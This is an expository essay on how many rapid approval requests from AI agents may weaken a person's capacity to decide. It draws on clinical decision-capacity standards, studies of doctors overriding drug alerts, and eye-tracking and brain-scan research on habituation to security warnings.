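# How the volume and speed of approval requests weaken people's capacity to decide

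## Decision capacity and what an approval request asks of it

An approval request is a message that halts an action until a person allows or refuses it. It is a common safeguard on AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's computer or accounts. Before a risky step, the agent stops and asks its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The safeguard depends on the principal actually deciding, but people who receive many requests in quick succession often seem to approve them without deciding. A similar problem appeared earlier among doctors receiving drug warnings, computer users receiving security warnings, and people signing consent forms.

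Suppose an agent is freeing space on a laptop. At nine in the morning, it sends its first request of the day, asking its principal for permission to permanently delete an old folder of scans. She opens the folder, finds the only copies of her tax records, and refuses. Suppose instead that the agent sends the same request as its eightieth of the day, at the end of a hectic hour, after she has allowed the previous seventy-nine. She presses "Allow" within two seconds, and the agent deletes the records.

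In both cases, the same woman answers the same request with the same intelligence and knowledge of her own taxes. The difference must therefore come from how the seventy-nine earlier requests affected her or her reasons for looking.

### The four abilities

The most developed account of what it takes to make a decision comes from medicine and law, where doctors have to know whether a patient may accept or refuse treatment for herself. Decision capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate and reason about a particular decision and to express a choice. Appelbaum and Grisso (1988), in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, drew these four abilities from the legal standards for competence. Two decades later Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, matched each one with questions that a doctor can put at the bedside. (He uses "competence"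 and "capacity" interchangeably, as many writers on the subject do.)

To test understanding, the doctor asks the patient to explain in her own words what is wrong, what the treatment is, how it might help or harm her, and what the alternatives are, including no treatment. For the deletion, the principal likewise needs to know what the folder holds, whether "permanently" rules out recovery, how much space she would gain, and what else could be deleted instead. The systematic review *Assessment of decisional capacity* covers some tests that also check whether the person knows she can refuse. A principal may be less sure of this if she suspects that refusing will ruin an hour of the agent's work.

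Appreciation is the recognition that the facts apply to oneself. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, a guide for investigators, illustrates this with drug trials. A participant who understands random assignment may compare it to flipping a coin, while one who appreciates it will say that she herself could get the placebo. The principal could likewise repeat the agent's message correctly without recognizing that it concerns her own records. Her lapse differs from what doctors usually see, though. Appelbaum names delusions and pathological distortion or denial as the most common causes of failed appreciation, and a principal who is merely busy has none of these. Some philosophers want appreciation to include a sense of what it would be like to live with each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* argues against this requirement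 because most people are poor at such forecasts and it would disqualify too many of them.

Reasoning means using the information to compare the options. Here the principal weighs some disk space against the chance that she will need the scans, and perhaps considers moving them to another drive. Her capacity depends on how she reaches the choice. Appelbaum states that patients have the right to make "unreasonable" choices. By the same rule, a principal may have full capacity and still delete her only copies, so the loss of the records does not by itself show that she was unfit to decide.

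The remaining ability, expressing a choice, is the simplest and the least mental of the four. A click is enough.

The software records only the click. The entry for the eightieth request shows that the principal expressed a choice, but not whether she understood the request, appreciated its consequences or weighed the alternatives. In a hospital, someone who doubts a patient's capacity can ask her to paraphrase what she was told, compare the options and explain her choice. The most widely used formal instrument for this, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, takes about twenty minutes, so interviews for eighty approvals would take nearly twenty-seven hours.

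Even trained observers judge capacity poorly without a structured method. Appelbaum describes a study of 302 medical inpatients with acute conditions, of whom as many as 48 percent may have lacked the capacity to consent. The clinical team had noticed only about a quarter of those cases. In another study, five physicians watched recordings of capacity assessments, and their judgments agreed no better than chance. Agreement rose considerably, but only to a moderate level, when physicians had specific legal standards to apply. An outsider looking at a principal's clicks has far less evidence than those physicians had.

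### One decision at one time

Clinicians now assess competence for a specific decision, at a particular time and in a particular context. Older law and medicine tended to treat it as something a person either had or lacked for all decisions. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, give the example of a patient who can make decisions with only immediate consequences but not decisions with long-term ones. Such a person could be competent to approve an agent's request to close a window but not its request to delete something permanently.

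Capacity can also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions patients whose medication leaves them drowsy or confused but who decide well between doses, and people with moderate dementia who lose focus in unfamiliar surroundings. Appelbaum adds that fever, lack of oxygen, sedation and fear can impair capacity. Because a patient's state can fluctuate, he advises doctors to evaluate her at least twice, at different times, before they conclude that she cannot decide. He also advises them to look for a cause they can remedy, sometimes just by bringing a trusted friend into the room.

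The definition allows for a situational loss of capacity, in which a normally capable person lacks the capacity for a decision while circumstances such as overload or haste last. This matters for approval requests because, if sedation can leave someone unable to follow a doctor's explanation for an afternoon, reading eighty messages could conceivably leave them unable to follow the last one.

The same body of thought also gives strong reasons for caution. Any acceptable account of capacity has to leave most ordinary adults with it most of the time, and Appelbaum would reserve a finding of incompetence for people at the very bottom of the performance curve. Abilities come in degrees, but the verdict on capacity is all-or-nothing, because somebody must have the final say and a person either has the authority to delete a folder or doesn't. By this standard, an approver who is only slower and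 sloppier than she was at nine o'clock would still count as capable.

On a widely held view, a person's decision-making abilities must be more secure when more is at stake. Drane argued for such a sliding scale in 1984, and Buchanan and Brock defended it in *Deciding for Others* (1990). They reason that an assessor can err by overruling a capable person or by leaving an incapable one unprotected, and that the second error grows worse as the possible harm grows. On this view, a patient who refuses life-saving treatment must show more ability than one who chooses between two similar antibiotics, and a principal must show more ability to approve deleting her only tax records than to approve clearing temporary files. Because allowing the tax records to be deleted is riskier than refusing, she might be competent to refuse but not, at the same moment, to allow it. Critics find this incoherent because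 a person's abilities do not shrink when the stakes rise. A cook who gets nine omelets in ten right has the same skill at breakfast as in an entrance exam for chef school. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications on the dispute. Of these, 22 supported raising the required level of ability with the risk, 12 supported requiring only stronger evidence of ability, and 7 endorsed neither position. The first two positions have much the same practical effect for the principal, because under both, an approval that is good enough for clearing temporary files may not be good enough for deleting the tax records.

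### Alerts, alarms and approval requests

People use "alert" and "alarm" loosely, and much of the evidence on approvals comes from studies of messages that were not quite approval requests. An alert gives information, such as a notice that the laptop's disk is 90 percent full, and the principal may read it and carry on. An alarm calls for action, such as a warning that the disk is failing and she must copy her files now. An approval request, such as the one to delete the folder, differs from both because her answer transfers authority. The agent has no permission to delete the scans until she presses "Allow".

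If she ignores the alarm, she loses her files, but if she ignores the approval request, the agent stalls and she keeps them. The request leads to harm only if she says yes. A weary person may still do so, because a stalled agent is a nuisance and pressing "Allow" gets it moving again at once, with no more effort than silencing a bell.

Many prompts both inform and ask for confirmation, such as a drug warning that interrupts a doctor's prescription. If she proceeds, she overrides the alert, which may be careless or correct. She is confirming her own action, which she has already thought about. A principal who approves an agent's request is authorising a step that someone else chose, and she may first learn of it from the request. Findings about doctors and drug warnings therefore apply only partly to agents' requests, and anyone who relies on them is more likely to underestimate than overestimate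 how much work an approval request demands.

### Overload, habituation and rubber-stamping

Overload and habituation can both weaken a person's decisions on approval requests, but they have different causes. Overload occurs when requests are too many or too complex for a person to attend to in the time available, and it ends when the queue shrinks. Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, and it can occur without time pressure. A principal who sees the same approval box twice a day for a year, always without harm, may habituate to it even with plenty of time to read it.

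Alert fatigue is declining responsiveness to alerts among people who receive many of them. It is called approval fatigue when the alerts are approval requests. Both terms describe behaviour without identifying its cause, which could be overload, habituation, or a sensible conclusion that the messages are rarely worth reading. Attributing a missed danger to "fatigue" therefore often doesn't explain why someone missed it.

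Rubber-stamping is approving without forming a judgement on the content of the request. It is tempting to infer it from a high approval rate, and the inference fails for a simple arithmetical reason. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of requests that are in fact dangerous or unwanted. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of those that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests that she refuses by mistake. Then

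approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

A high approval rate for AI agents' requests is weak evidence of rubber-stamping unless we also know how many of the requests deserved refusal. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are unwanted. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 10 and approves 99 percent. A reviewer who catches half of them, and refuses nothing else, approves 99.5 percent. One who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100 percent, only one percentage point above the perfect reviewer's. A reviewer who refuses 10 requests at random, without reading any, also approves 99 percent, but on average catches only 1 percent of the unwanted ones.

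Speed is a better clue, but it can also mislead. Faden and Beauchamp, in *A Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), point out that a physician undergoing a procedure she already fully understands could give well-informed consent without anyone disclosing anything to her. Similarly, a principal who created the folder an hour ago as scratch space can allow its deletion in one second and still have judged the content as well as anyone could. An investigator could better establish rubber-stamping by including requests that plainly deserve refusal and counting how many are approved, or by asking people afterwards what they allowed.

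### What has failed?

When the volume and speed of requests lead to a bad approval, there are several possible explanations. The principal may have lost the capacity to decide, so that by the eightieth request she could not have understood or weighed the deletion even if she had tried. She may have kept her abilities but not used them. Or she may have decided, reasonably enough after seventy-nine harmless requests, that reading the next one was not worth her time, in which case the lost records are a consequence of a defensible policy. The fault may also lie in the message, if nothing in it indicated that the folder contained anything important.

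In medicine, consent from a patient who lacks capacity is invalid, as Appelbaum notes. By the same reasoning, if the principal lacked capacity when giving the eightieth approval, the agent never had permission to delete the folder. Whether the law would treat tiredness alone as a lack of capacity is a separate question. If the principal had capacity but did not use it, the permission was valid, though carelessly given.

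It is hard to tell from a single click which of these cases applies. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, a paper on how assessors should judge ability, makes a comparison with arithmetic. A wrong answer to a sum is some evidence that a person cannot do it, but not proof. An assessor can be nearly certain only if the person keeps failing in many different circumstances. The obvious experiment would be to stop the principal at the eightieth request and ask her Appelbaum's questions: what is in the folder, what happens if it is removed, and why allow it? If she opens the folder and answers well, she evidently has the capacity now. It is less clear whether she had it a moment earlier, because the interruption gave her the time and the prompt to think that she had lacked during the stream of requests.

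## How clinicians respond to too many alerts

Researchers have counted doctors' responses to computer warnings for more than twenty years. They can also check the patient's chart to see whether a warning deserved attention and what happened after a doctor dismissed it, which a log of a principal's clicks doesn't show.

### From prescription to override

Suppose a doctor prescribes codeine for a patient whose record lists an allergy to morphine. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how software at a large teaching hospital in Alabama checks for such conflicts. The software compares the order with the patient's recorded allergies, looking for the same drug, a drug of the same class, or a drug in the same wider group of allergens. Codeine and morphine share a class, so an alert appears and the order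 stops. The doctor can accept the alert, or override it and pick a reason from a list.

Similar checks look for excessive doses, duplicate prescriptions and drugs that interact badly. Overriding an alert takes more effort in some hospitals than in others. Van der Sijs's doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), mentions systems that require a password or a reason for the most dangerous combinations, others that let doctors click the message away, and one that never lets them override a penicillin-allergy alert.

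To handle an alert well, the doctor has to read it, understand it, weigh the drug's benefits against its risks for this patient, and then press the button she intends to. She can make a mistake at any of these steps, and following the alert can also be a mistake. If the "allergy" was a bout of nausea after morphine years ago, cancelling the codeine may leave a patient in pain for no good reason.

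### How often doctors override

Writers on the subject usually report that doctors override 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), which searched the literature up to the end of 2004 and found 17 papers on overriding, nine of which gave numbers. The full review, reprinted in van der Sijs's thesis, also lists exceptions that people tend to leave out when they repeat the range. In one hospital, doctors overrode only 27 percent of alerts about serious overdoses. In a Montreal study, they overrode 35 percent of interaction alerts, though the reviewers suspected that many other interaction alerts had been counted under a separate "toxicity" category. The range covers different kinds of alert in different hospitals, so it is not an estimate of what a typical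 doctor does.

A later review found nearly the same range. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 studies, a few of which were also in the earlier review, and reported average override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent.

In hospitals that researchers have followed over time, doctors have come to override a larger share of allergy alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of two large academic medical centres where the override rate rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013. The share of alerts that doctors accepted therefore fell by about a quarter, from 16.7 to 12.4 percent. Opioids set off more of these alerts than any other drugs, and *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger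 and colleagues, 2015) found that the override rate for opioid alerts at two Boston hospitals had reached 89.7 percent by 2013.

The override rate was higher still at the Alabama hospital, where prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of the 101,492 allergy alerts that the software issued for 9,111 patients in 2023. This rate can't extend the earlier trend because it comes from a different hospital with different software. It barely varied with the severity of the recorded reaction. Prescribers overrode 98.5 percent of alerts when the reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9 percent when it was not.

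Masud and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the alerts were mostly useless. In 70 percent of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, often after someone had recorded the allergy, and only 9.7 percent of alerts involved an exact match between the drug and the allergen. The second is that overriding had become automatic. Physicians at the hospital said informally that they often anticipate these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. One comparison favours the second explanation. If prescribers were using a patient's history to dismiss false alarms, they should have been noticeably more cautious when the hospital had no record of giving the patient that drug, but they overrode 98.8 percent of the alerts in those cases. This suggests little case-by-case judgement, though it isn't decisive, because some of these patients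 may have taken the drug elsewhere and many of the suspected cross-reactions carry little risk.

### Overload or desensitisation?

A high override rate doesn't explain why doctors override alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two possible explanations, cognitive overload and desensitisation, their term for habituation to the same alert over time. If doctors are overloaded, a hospital should send fewer useless alerts, but if they are desensitised, it might do better to retire old alerts or change how they look.

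The data covered 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as that a patient was due for a flu vaccine, and about 326,000 alerts on drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4 percent of the reminders and 0.0 percent of the drug alerts.

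If overload was responsible, acceptance should have been lower among clinicians with more work, more complicated work, or more uninformative alerts. Ancker and colleagues measured workload by the number of patients and visits per year. They measured complexity by the number of alerts per visit and of other illnesses among a clinician's patients, and for drug alerts also by the clinician's use of tests and standard order sets. They couldn't judge the usefulness of more than a million alerts by hand, so they measured uninformative alerts by counting repeats, which were alerts the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

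The table gives their estimates with the other factors held constant. Each number is a ratio of acceptance rates, with its 95 percent confidence interval in brackets. A ratio below 1 means lower acceptance, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders | Acceptance of drug alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more visits a year | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
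| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) | 1.49 (1.03–2.17) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 1.91 (1.39–2.64) | 1.39 (0.44–4.39) |
| One more type of illness per patient | 0.49 (0.23–1.03) | 0.37 (0.05–2.74) |
| Repeats higher by five percentage points | 0.90 (0.86–0.95) | 0.84 (0.68–1.03) |
| One more order set per visit | not included | 1.68 (0.76–3.71) |
| One more laboratory test per visit | not included | 0.80 (0.41–1.56) |
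| Nurse practitioner instead of physician | 0.79 (0.57–1.10) | 4.56 (1.72–12.06) |

The results were clearest for reminders. Acceptance was 30 percent lower with each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20 percent would accept 14 percent. It was a further 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. For drug alerts, the effect of repeats was about as large but less certain, partly because acceptance was already close to zero and could not fall much further. The ratio for nurse practitioners is large, but they still accepted only 0.9 percent of drug alerts, compared with 0.2 percent for physicians.

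These results fit the overload explanation, but they also fit more ordinary ones. A doctor who has time to act on only one recommendation per visit would accept a third of her reminders when she gets three and a quarter when she gets four, even if she reads each one with the same care. When a reminder had already been overridden once, clinicians overrode it again 87.9 percent of the time, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9 percent. These rates could reflect inattention, but they could also reflect consistent decisions, since the same clinician, or a colleague in the same position, would often have had the same reason to override the alert again.

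In one result, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders (ratio 1.91), the opposite of the effect expected from overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured patient characteristic, such as taking many drugs at once, explains this.

The number of visits a year made no difference to how clinicians responded to alerts, but workload could still matter, because yearly visits are a poor measure of how rushed someone is. A doctor who works five days a week sees more patients in a year than one who works two, without being any more rushed on a given afternoon. Ancker and colleagues had no information on time pressure or interruptions. They also compared clinicians' averages with one another, so their study can't show whether a clinician becomes less responsive between the first alert of the morning and the fortieth, as someone might over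 eighty approval requests.

The researchers tested desensitisation separately. If clinicians grow numb to an alert, acceptance should be highest when the alert is new and then fall. Six new reminders, with responses from 46 clinicians, had run long enough to check this. Only acceptance of a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 peaked early and then declined, probably because more patients had got the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

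This is evidence against desensitisation to a particular message, although six reminders are not many. It is weaker evidence about alerts in general, because the median clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, which may already have made them indifferent to any new one. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such exposure may have hidden both effects. They also cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

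### What doctors were thinking

Hospital logs record how doctors respond to alerts but not why, so van der Sijs watched doctors at work and then asked them to explain their responses. She gave 18 junior doctors 36 prescriptions to enter for six invented patients. They worked under time pressure in a noisy room, and a pager interrupted them. The doctors thought they were testing how easy the software was to use. She had designed the prescriptions to set off 13 alerts, seven of which a doctor ought to override.

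The doctors handled 30 percent of the alerts wrongly. Only eight of those errors, or 13 percent, were automatic, meaning the doctor acted without conscious attention. Those eight errors amount to about 4 percent of the 211 alerts, but Ancker and colleagues quote the 13 percent as if it were a share of all alerts. One doctor answered four of his 13 alerts automatically and admitted to missing some because he was entering orders so fast.

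In 63 percent of the errors, the doctor had applied a rule that was wrong or didn't fit the case. For example, combining captopril, a blood pressure drug, with a diuretic can cause a severe drop in blood pressure, but only when captopril is started in a patient already taking the diuretic. The software couldn't detect this, so it issued the alert for every patient on both drugs. Doctors at van der Sijs's hospital overrode this alert about 281 times a month, more than any other interaction alert, and they were usually right to. In the test, captopril was the new drug, so the correct response was to lower the dose. Most of the doctors overrode the alert or otherwise mishandled it, probably because overriding it had usually been right.

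Many of these clinicians knew about the danger and could explain it in an interview minutes later. After hundreds of harmless alerts, they had good reason to expect another, and the alert's wording did little to help them spot the exception. Their failure differs from exhaustion and from no longer noticing a familiar alert box.

### When the override is right

The main objection to treating override rates as a measure of failure is that many overrides are clinically correct. To find out how many, pharmacists or physicians check the charts and compare each override with guidelines and the doctor's stated reason. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these judges agreed well with one another. The ranges below are as stated in the review.

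| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |
| Older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |

Doctors are usually right to override allergy alerts but often wrong to override alerts about older patients or kidney function. The review's ranges are approximate. In one study it lists, evaluators considered only 12 percent of kidney alert overrides appropriate, well below the stated minimum.

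Estimates of how often clinicians were right to override drug interaction alerts vary so widely that they support almost no conclusion. The study that found 12 percent for kidney alerts found the same figure for interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, found 68.2 percent for interaction alerts in the same three years, even though its sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most alerts. The overrides that the judges rejected involved drug combinations that raised the risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to drugs that act on serotonin.

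Evidence of this kind counters the claim that doctors' overrides are mostly dangerous, but it doesn't show that the doctors were paying attention. If nine in ten allergy alerts at a hospital are useless, a doctor who overrides them all without reading them will be right nine times in ten. In van der Sijs's test, responses to 12 alerts were counted as errors solely because the doctor took the right action for a wrong reason. A chart review could easily have judged those responses appropriate.

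An overall override rate doesn't show how often doctors override correct alerts, which is the more useful figure. The 2006 review includes a rare example of a study that measured both. Doctors at a New York hospital overrode 68 percent of all alerts about doses for patients with kidney disease, and 48 percent of the correct ones. They could evidently tell correct alerts from incorrect ones to some degree, but they still dismissed almost half of the correct ones.

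The volume of alerts seems to affect how well clinicians decide as well as how often they override. Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner, in which experts identified the inappropriate overrides. Only the number of noncritical alerts arriving at the same time predicted these overrides. This is better evidence of harm from too many alerts at once than any override rate, because an override rate also counts appropriate overrides.

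A hospital also needs to know what the doctor did next. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons doctors give for an override, and the alert has worked if they do monitor the patient, but they may not. Half of the doctors in the Rotterdam test said they would order a heart tracing after overriding an alert about heart rhythm, while other studies that van der Sijs cites found that doctors rarely record one. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, advise hospitals to track how many alerts each role receives, whether anyone can act on them, how long people take to respond, why they override, and what happens to the patient. Some systems don't even log every alert. The Rotterdam software kept no record of alerts that led a doctor to cancel an order, so its log contained only overrides.

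### Harm to patients

Poly and colleagues report an intensive care study in which inappropriate alert overrides were associated with higher odds of an adverse drug event, an injury caused by a medicine (odds ratio 6.14). Masud and colleagues also cite a sixfold increase in risk. Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at adverse events, and the review lists these events as increased in all five.

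The absolute numbers are much less alarming. In three older studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, adverse events followed 2.3, 2.5 and 6 percent of overridden alerts. Two of those studies also reported preventable adverse events, which followed 0.8 percent of overrides in one study and none in the other, which covered only allergy alerts. At the 0.8 percent rate, a hospital with 100,000 overrides a year would have 800 preventable adverse events. Légat and colleagues found only one study that reported patient outcomes after allergy alerts, and in that study, too, overrides seldom led to harm.

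There is decent evidence that wrongly overriding an alert endangers the patient, but little evidence on how many patients are hurt because doctors receive too many alerts. All of these studies are observational, and wrong overrides may be concentrated among sicker patients on riskier drugs, who would have had more adverse events anyway. An injury after an override also doesn't show that the doctor was tired of alerts or had failed to read this one. The doctor may have read it and applied the wrong rule, as the doctors in Rotterdam did in most of their errors.

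## How people stop seeing software warnings

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians pay less attention to a new reminder over time, but they could judge attention only by whether a clinician accepted the reminder. Researchers who study security warnings on computers and phones have measured attention more directly, by recording where people look, how they move the mouse, and how strongly the visual areas of their brains respond. Much of this work comes from one group, originally at Brigham Young University, whose main finding is that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it only a few times.

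### How habituation works

Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning. Biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, including insects, fish and single-celled protozoa. An animal that has learned to ignore a harmless noise saves its energy for responding to sounds that matter.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain the process with a theory from 1970. When someone first sees a warning, her brain forms a mental model of it. When a warning appears again, her brain unconsciously compares it with the model. If the two are similar enough, her response weakens and she relies on the model instead of looking closely. Each further match makes the model more stable. If the warning looks different, her attention returns. If she sees no warnings for a while, she begins to forget the model, and her attention partly recovers.

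The principal with eighty approval requests sees nearly the same box each time. The layout, the wording and the position of the "Allow" button are exactly what she expects, and only the folder's name is new. She may therefore respond to the eightieth box as another copy of the seventy-ninth, although the folder's name is the one thing she needs to read.

Habituation is different from habit. A habit is a learned action that a cue triggers because the action has worked before, such as pressing "Allow" to get a box off the screen. Habituation weakens attention and doesn't require any action. The same click can involve both, and a log of clicks isn't enough to tell them apart.

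Habituation differs from tiredness, although the term "alert fatigue" blurs the two. Tired people respond weakly to everything, while habituated people respond weakly only to the familiar stimulus and things that resemble it. An unfamiliar message is therefore a good way to tell them apart, because someone who responds strongly to it was not too tired to pay attention. Rest is a worse test because it helps with both.

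### Five days of brain scans

In 2014, Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them images of warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas fell sharply. It also fell for images of ordinary software, but less. The researchers concluded that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works rather than a result of laziness or carelessness.

That study couldn't show whether a night's rest undoes the effect, so Vance and colleagues ran a longer one. Fifteen people aged 19 to 29 each lay in a scanner at the same time every day for five days. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds apiece and rated how severe the content of each warning was. The images included 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of these warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied between showings, with changes such as an added symbol,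 a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also included 20 images of ordinary software each day that participants had never seen, as a baseline for tiredness, because a participant who was merely tired would have responded less to these as well.

An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The average fell by about a fifth, from 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, participants lost roughly a quarter of a fixation with each repetition, or about three-quarters of one between the first and fourth viewings. By the next day they had regained only 0.37 of a fixation, about half of what they had lost, so each session started from a lower point than the one before.

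The scans showed a similar pattern. Activity in the visual areas declined with repetition and partly recovered overnight, except before the last session, when the researchers detected no significant recovery. With only 15 participants, that exception may not mean much.

Fixations on the changing warnings declined too, but about a third more slowly within a session and about a fifth more slowly over the week. Two earlier papers had also found an advantage for changing warnings: *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), using brain scans and mouse movements, and *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016), using eye tracking. The longer study found that the advantage lasts for at least a week of heavy exposure, but that changing the warnings did not help attention recover more overnight.

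Some of the decline may reflect efficient recognition, since people need fewer glances to take in a picture they recognise. The participants were also still making judgements. Vance and colleagues report in an appendix that participants rated 99.8 percent of the images, and that they rated security warnings as more severe than ordinary software messages. A person might look less at a warning because she already knows what it is and has decided to obey it. These measurements therefore don't show whether less attention leads to worse decisions. To find that out, the researchers had to watch people make decisions.

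### Three weeks of risky apps

For three weeks, 102 students with Android phones used an app store that Vance and colleagues had secretly built. Each weekday the students had to choose three of ten little-known apps, install them and rank them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper, but four were alarming: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling their browsing data.

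The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked for any of these four permissions, and warned that a student who reviewed too many such apps might lose course credit. Students had to pass a quiz on which permissions to refuse before they could begin.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, far fewer than most clinicians face. At the start, they refused 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55 percent, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76 percent. The store used 16 variations for the second group and switched to a new set of four every four days.

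Time away from the warnings helped here as well. Students' odds of refusing a risky app were about twice as high after a break of at least a day, although this estimate is imprecise.

Many of the students stopped applying the rule to the list on the screen, and neither overload nor ignorance can explain the decline. They saw only five warnings a day, they knew the rule, and in a survey at the end they rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7.

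Researchers call the main rival explanation the "crying wolf" effect. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the danger wasn't real. Refusing also took a little more work, since a student who turned down one app had to find another. A student who noticed this might read every warning and install the app anyway.

Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet the group with changing warnings kept refusing far more often. This argument is convincing for the 21-point gap between the groups, because people can't learn whether an app is dangerous from a red background or an animation. It is less convincing for the decline that both groups shared. Refusals fell by 11 points even with changing warnings, and this could be partly because some students read the warnings and stopped believing them.

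The changing designs therefore slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The experiment ran for only three weeks, so it can't show whether the gap would last for a year.

### Warnings that resemble other messages

Habituation to one stimulus can carry over to others that look like it, which psychologists call generalisation. This can easily happen with software, because people see many messages that are designed to look alike. Apple and Microsoft publish design guidelines so that messages in different programs have a consistent look, and one study of 40,191 Android users found that they received about 26 notifications a day. People might therefore already be habituated to a security warning the first time they see it.

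In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this on 600 people recruited online. Participants had ten seconds to decide whether each image showed a cartoon Batman or a photographed one, and believed wrong answers would reduce their pay. After each answer, a small box reported their score, and they had to click "continue". For half of the participants, a different message, apparently triggered by the website the image came from, replaced the score box after the first image. The others saw this message after their fifteenth image, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

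The researchers used four security messages that resembled the score box to different degrees. The percentages below follow from the odds in their results.

| Security message | Resemblance to the score box | Clicked through with no score boxes before it | Clicked through after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Installing a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
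| Opening a spreadsheet that contains macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |
| Saving a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |

Participants became much more willing to share their location after clicking through a series of harmless boxes unrelated to security. The evidence for a similar effect with add-ons is weaker, because the result only just passes a one-tailed significance test. Responses to the two messages that looked different did not change significantly.

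A fifth group saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. Participants responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 score boxes as after none, but they responded to the location request about 1.1 seconds sooner after 14. The researchers infer that the participants were habituated and not tired.

The inference is sound for this experiment, but clicking through 14 boxes in about five minutes would hardly tire anyone. The duck result shows that habituation can develop without tiredness, but after eighty requests in a hectic hour, a person could well suffer from both. Vance and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have sped up because they had become absorbed in the task or had learned where to click.

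The difference between similar and dissimilar messages is also less clear than it appears from the click-through rates. Participants responded to the request to save a program file about half a second sooner when it came after 14 score boxes, a statistically significant change by the study's own figures. Very few people clicked through that message in either position, so quicker responses had little chance to show up as worse decisions.

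Response times to the score box fell steeply and levelled off after about four exposures. If approval boxes work the same way, most of the decline in attention would come within the first few requests of a session.

In a longer paper with the same title, the group (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, which again found that habituation to routine notifications carries over to security warnings. Making a warning look different or require a different response reduced the effect. The researchers argue that because the process is unconscious, it can affect even people who could tell a warning from a notification if asked. This fits the earlier experiment, in which participants expressed similar concern about the security messages whether or not they had just dismissed 14 score boxes.

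### Warnings that people heed

Before 2013, many security experts thought warnings were useless, and several laboratory studies seemed to support them. Vance and colleagues cite one by Krol and colleagues in which 81 percent of participants ignored a download warning. More than half of those participants blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Their explanation is weak evidence of habituation, though, because people can't reliably report a process they aren't aware of.

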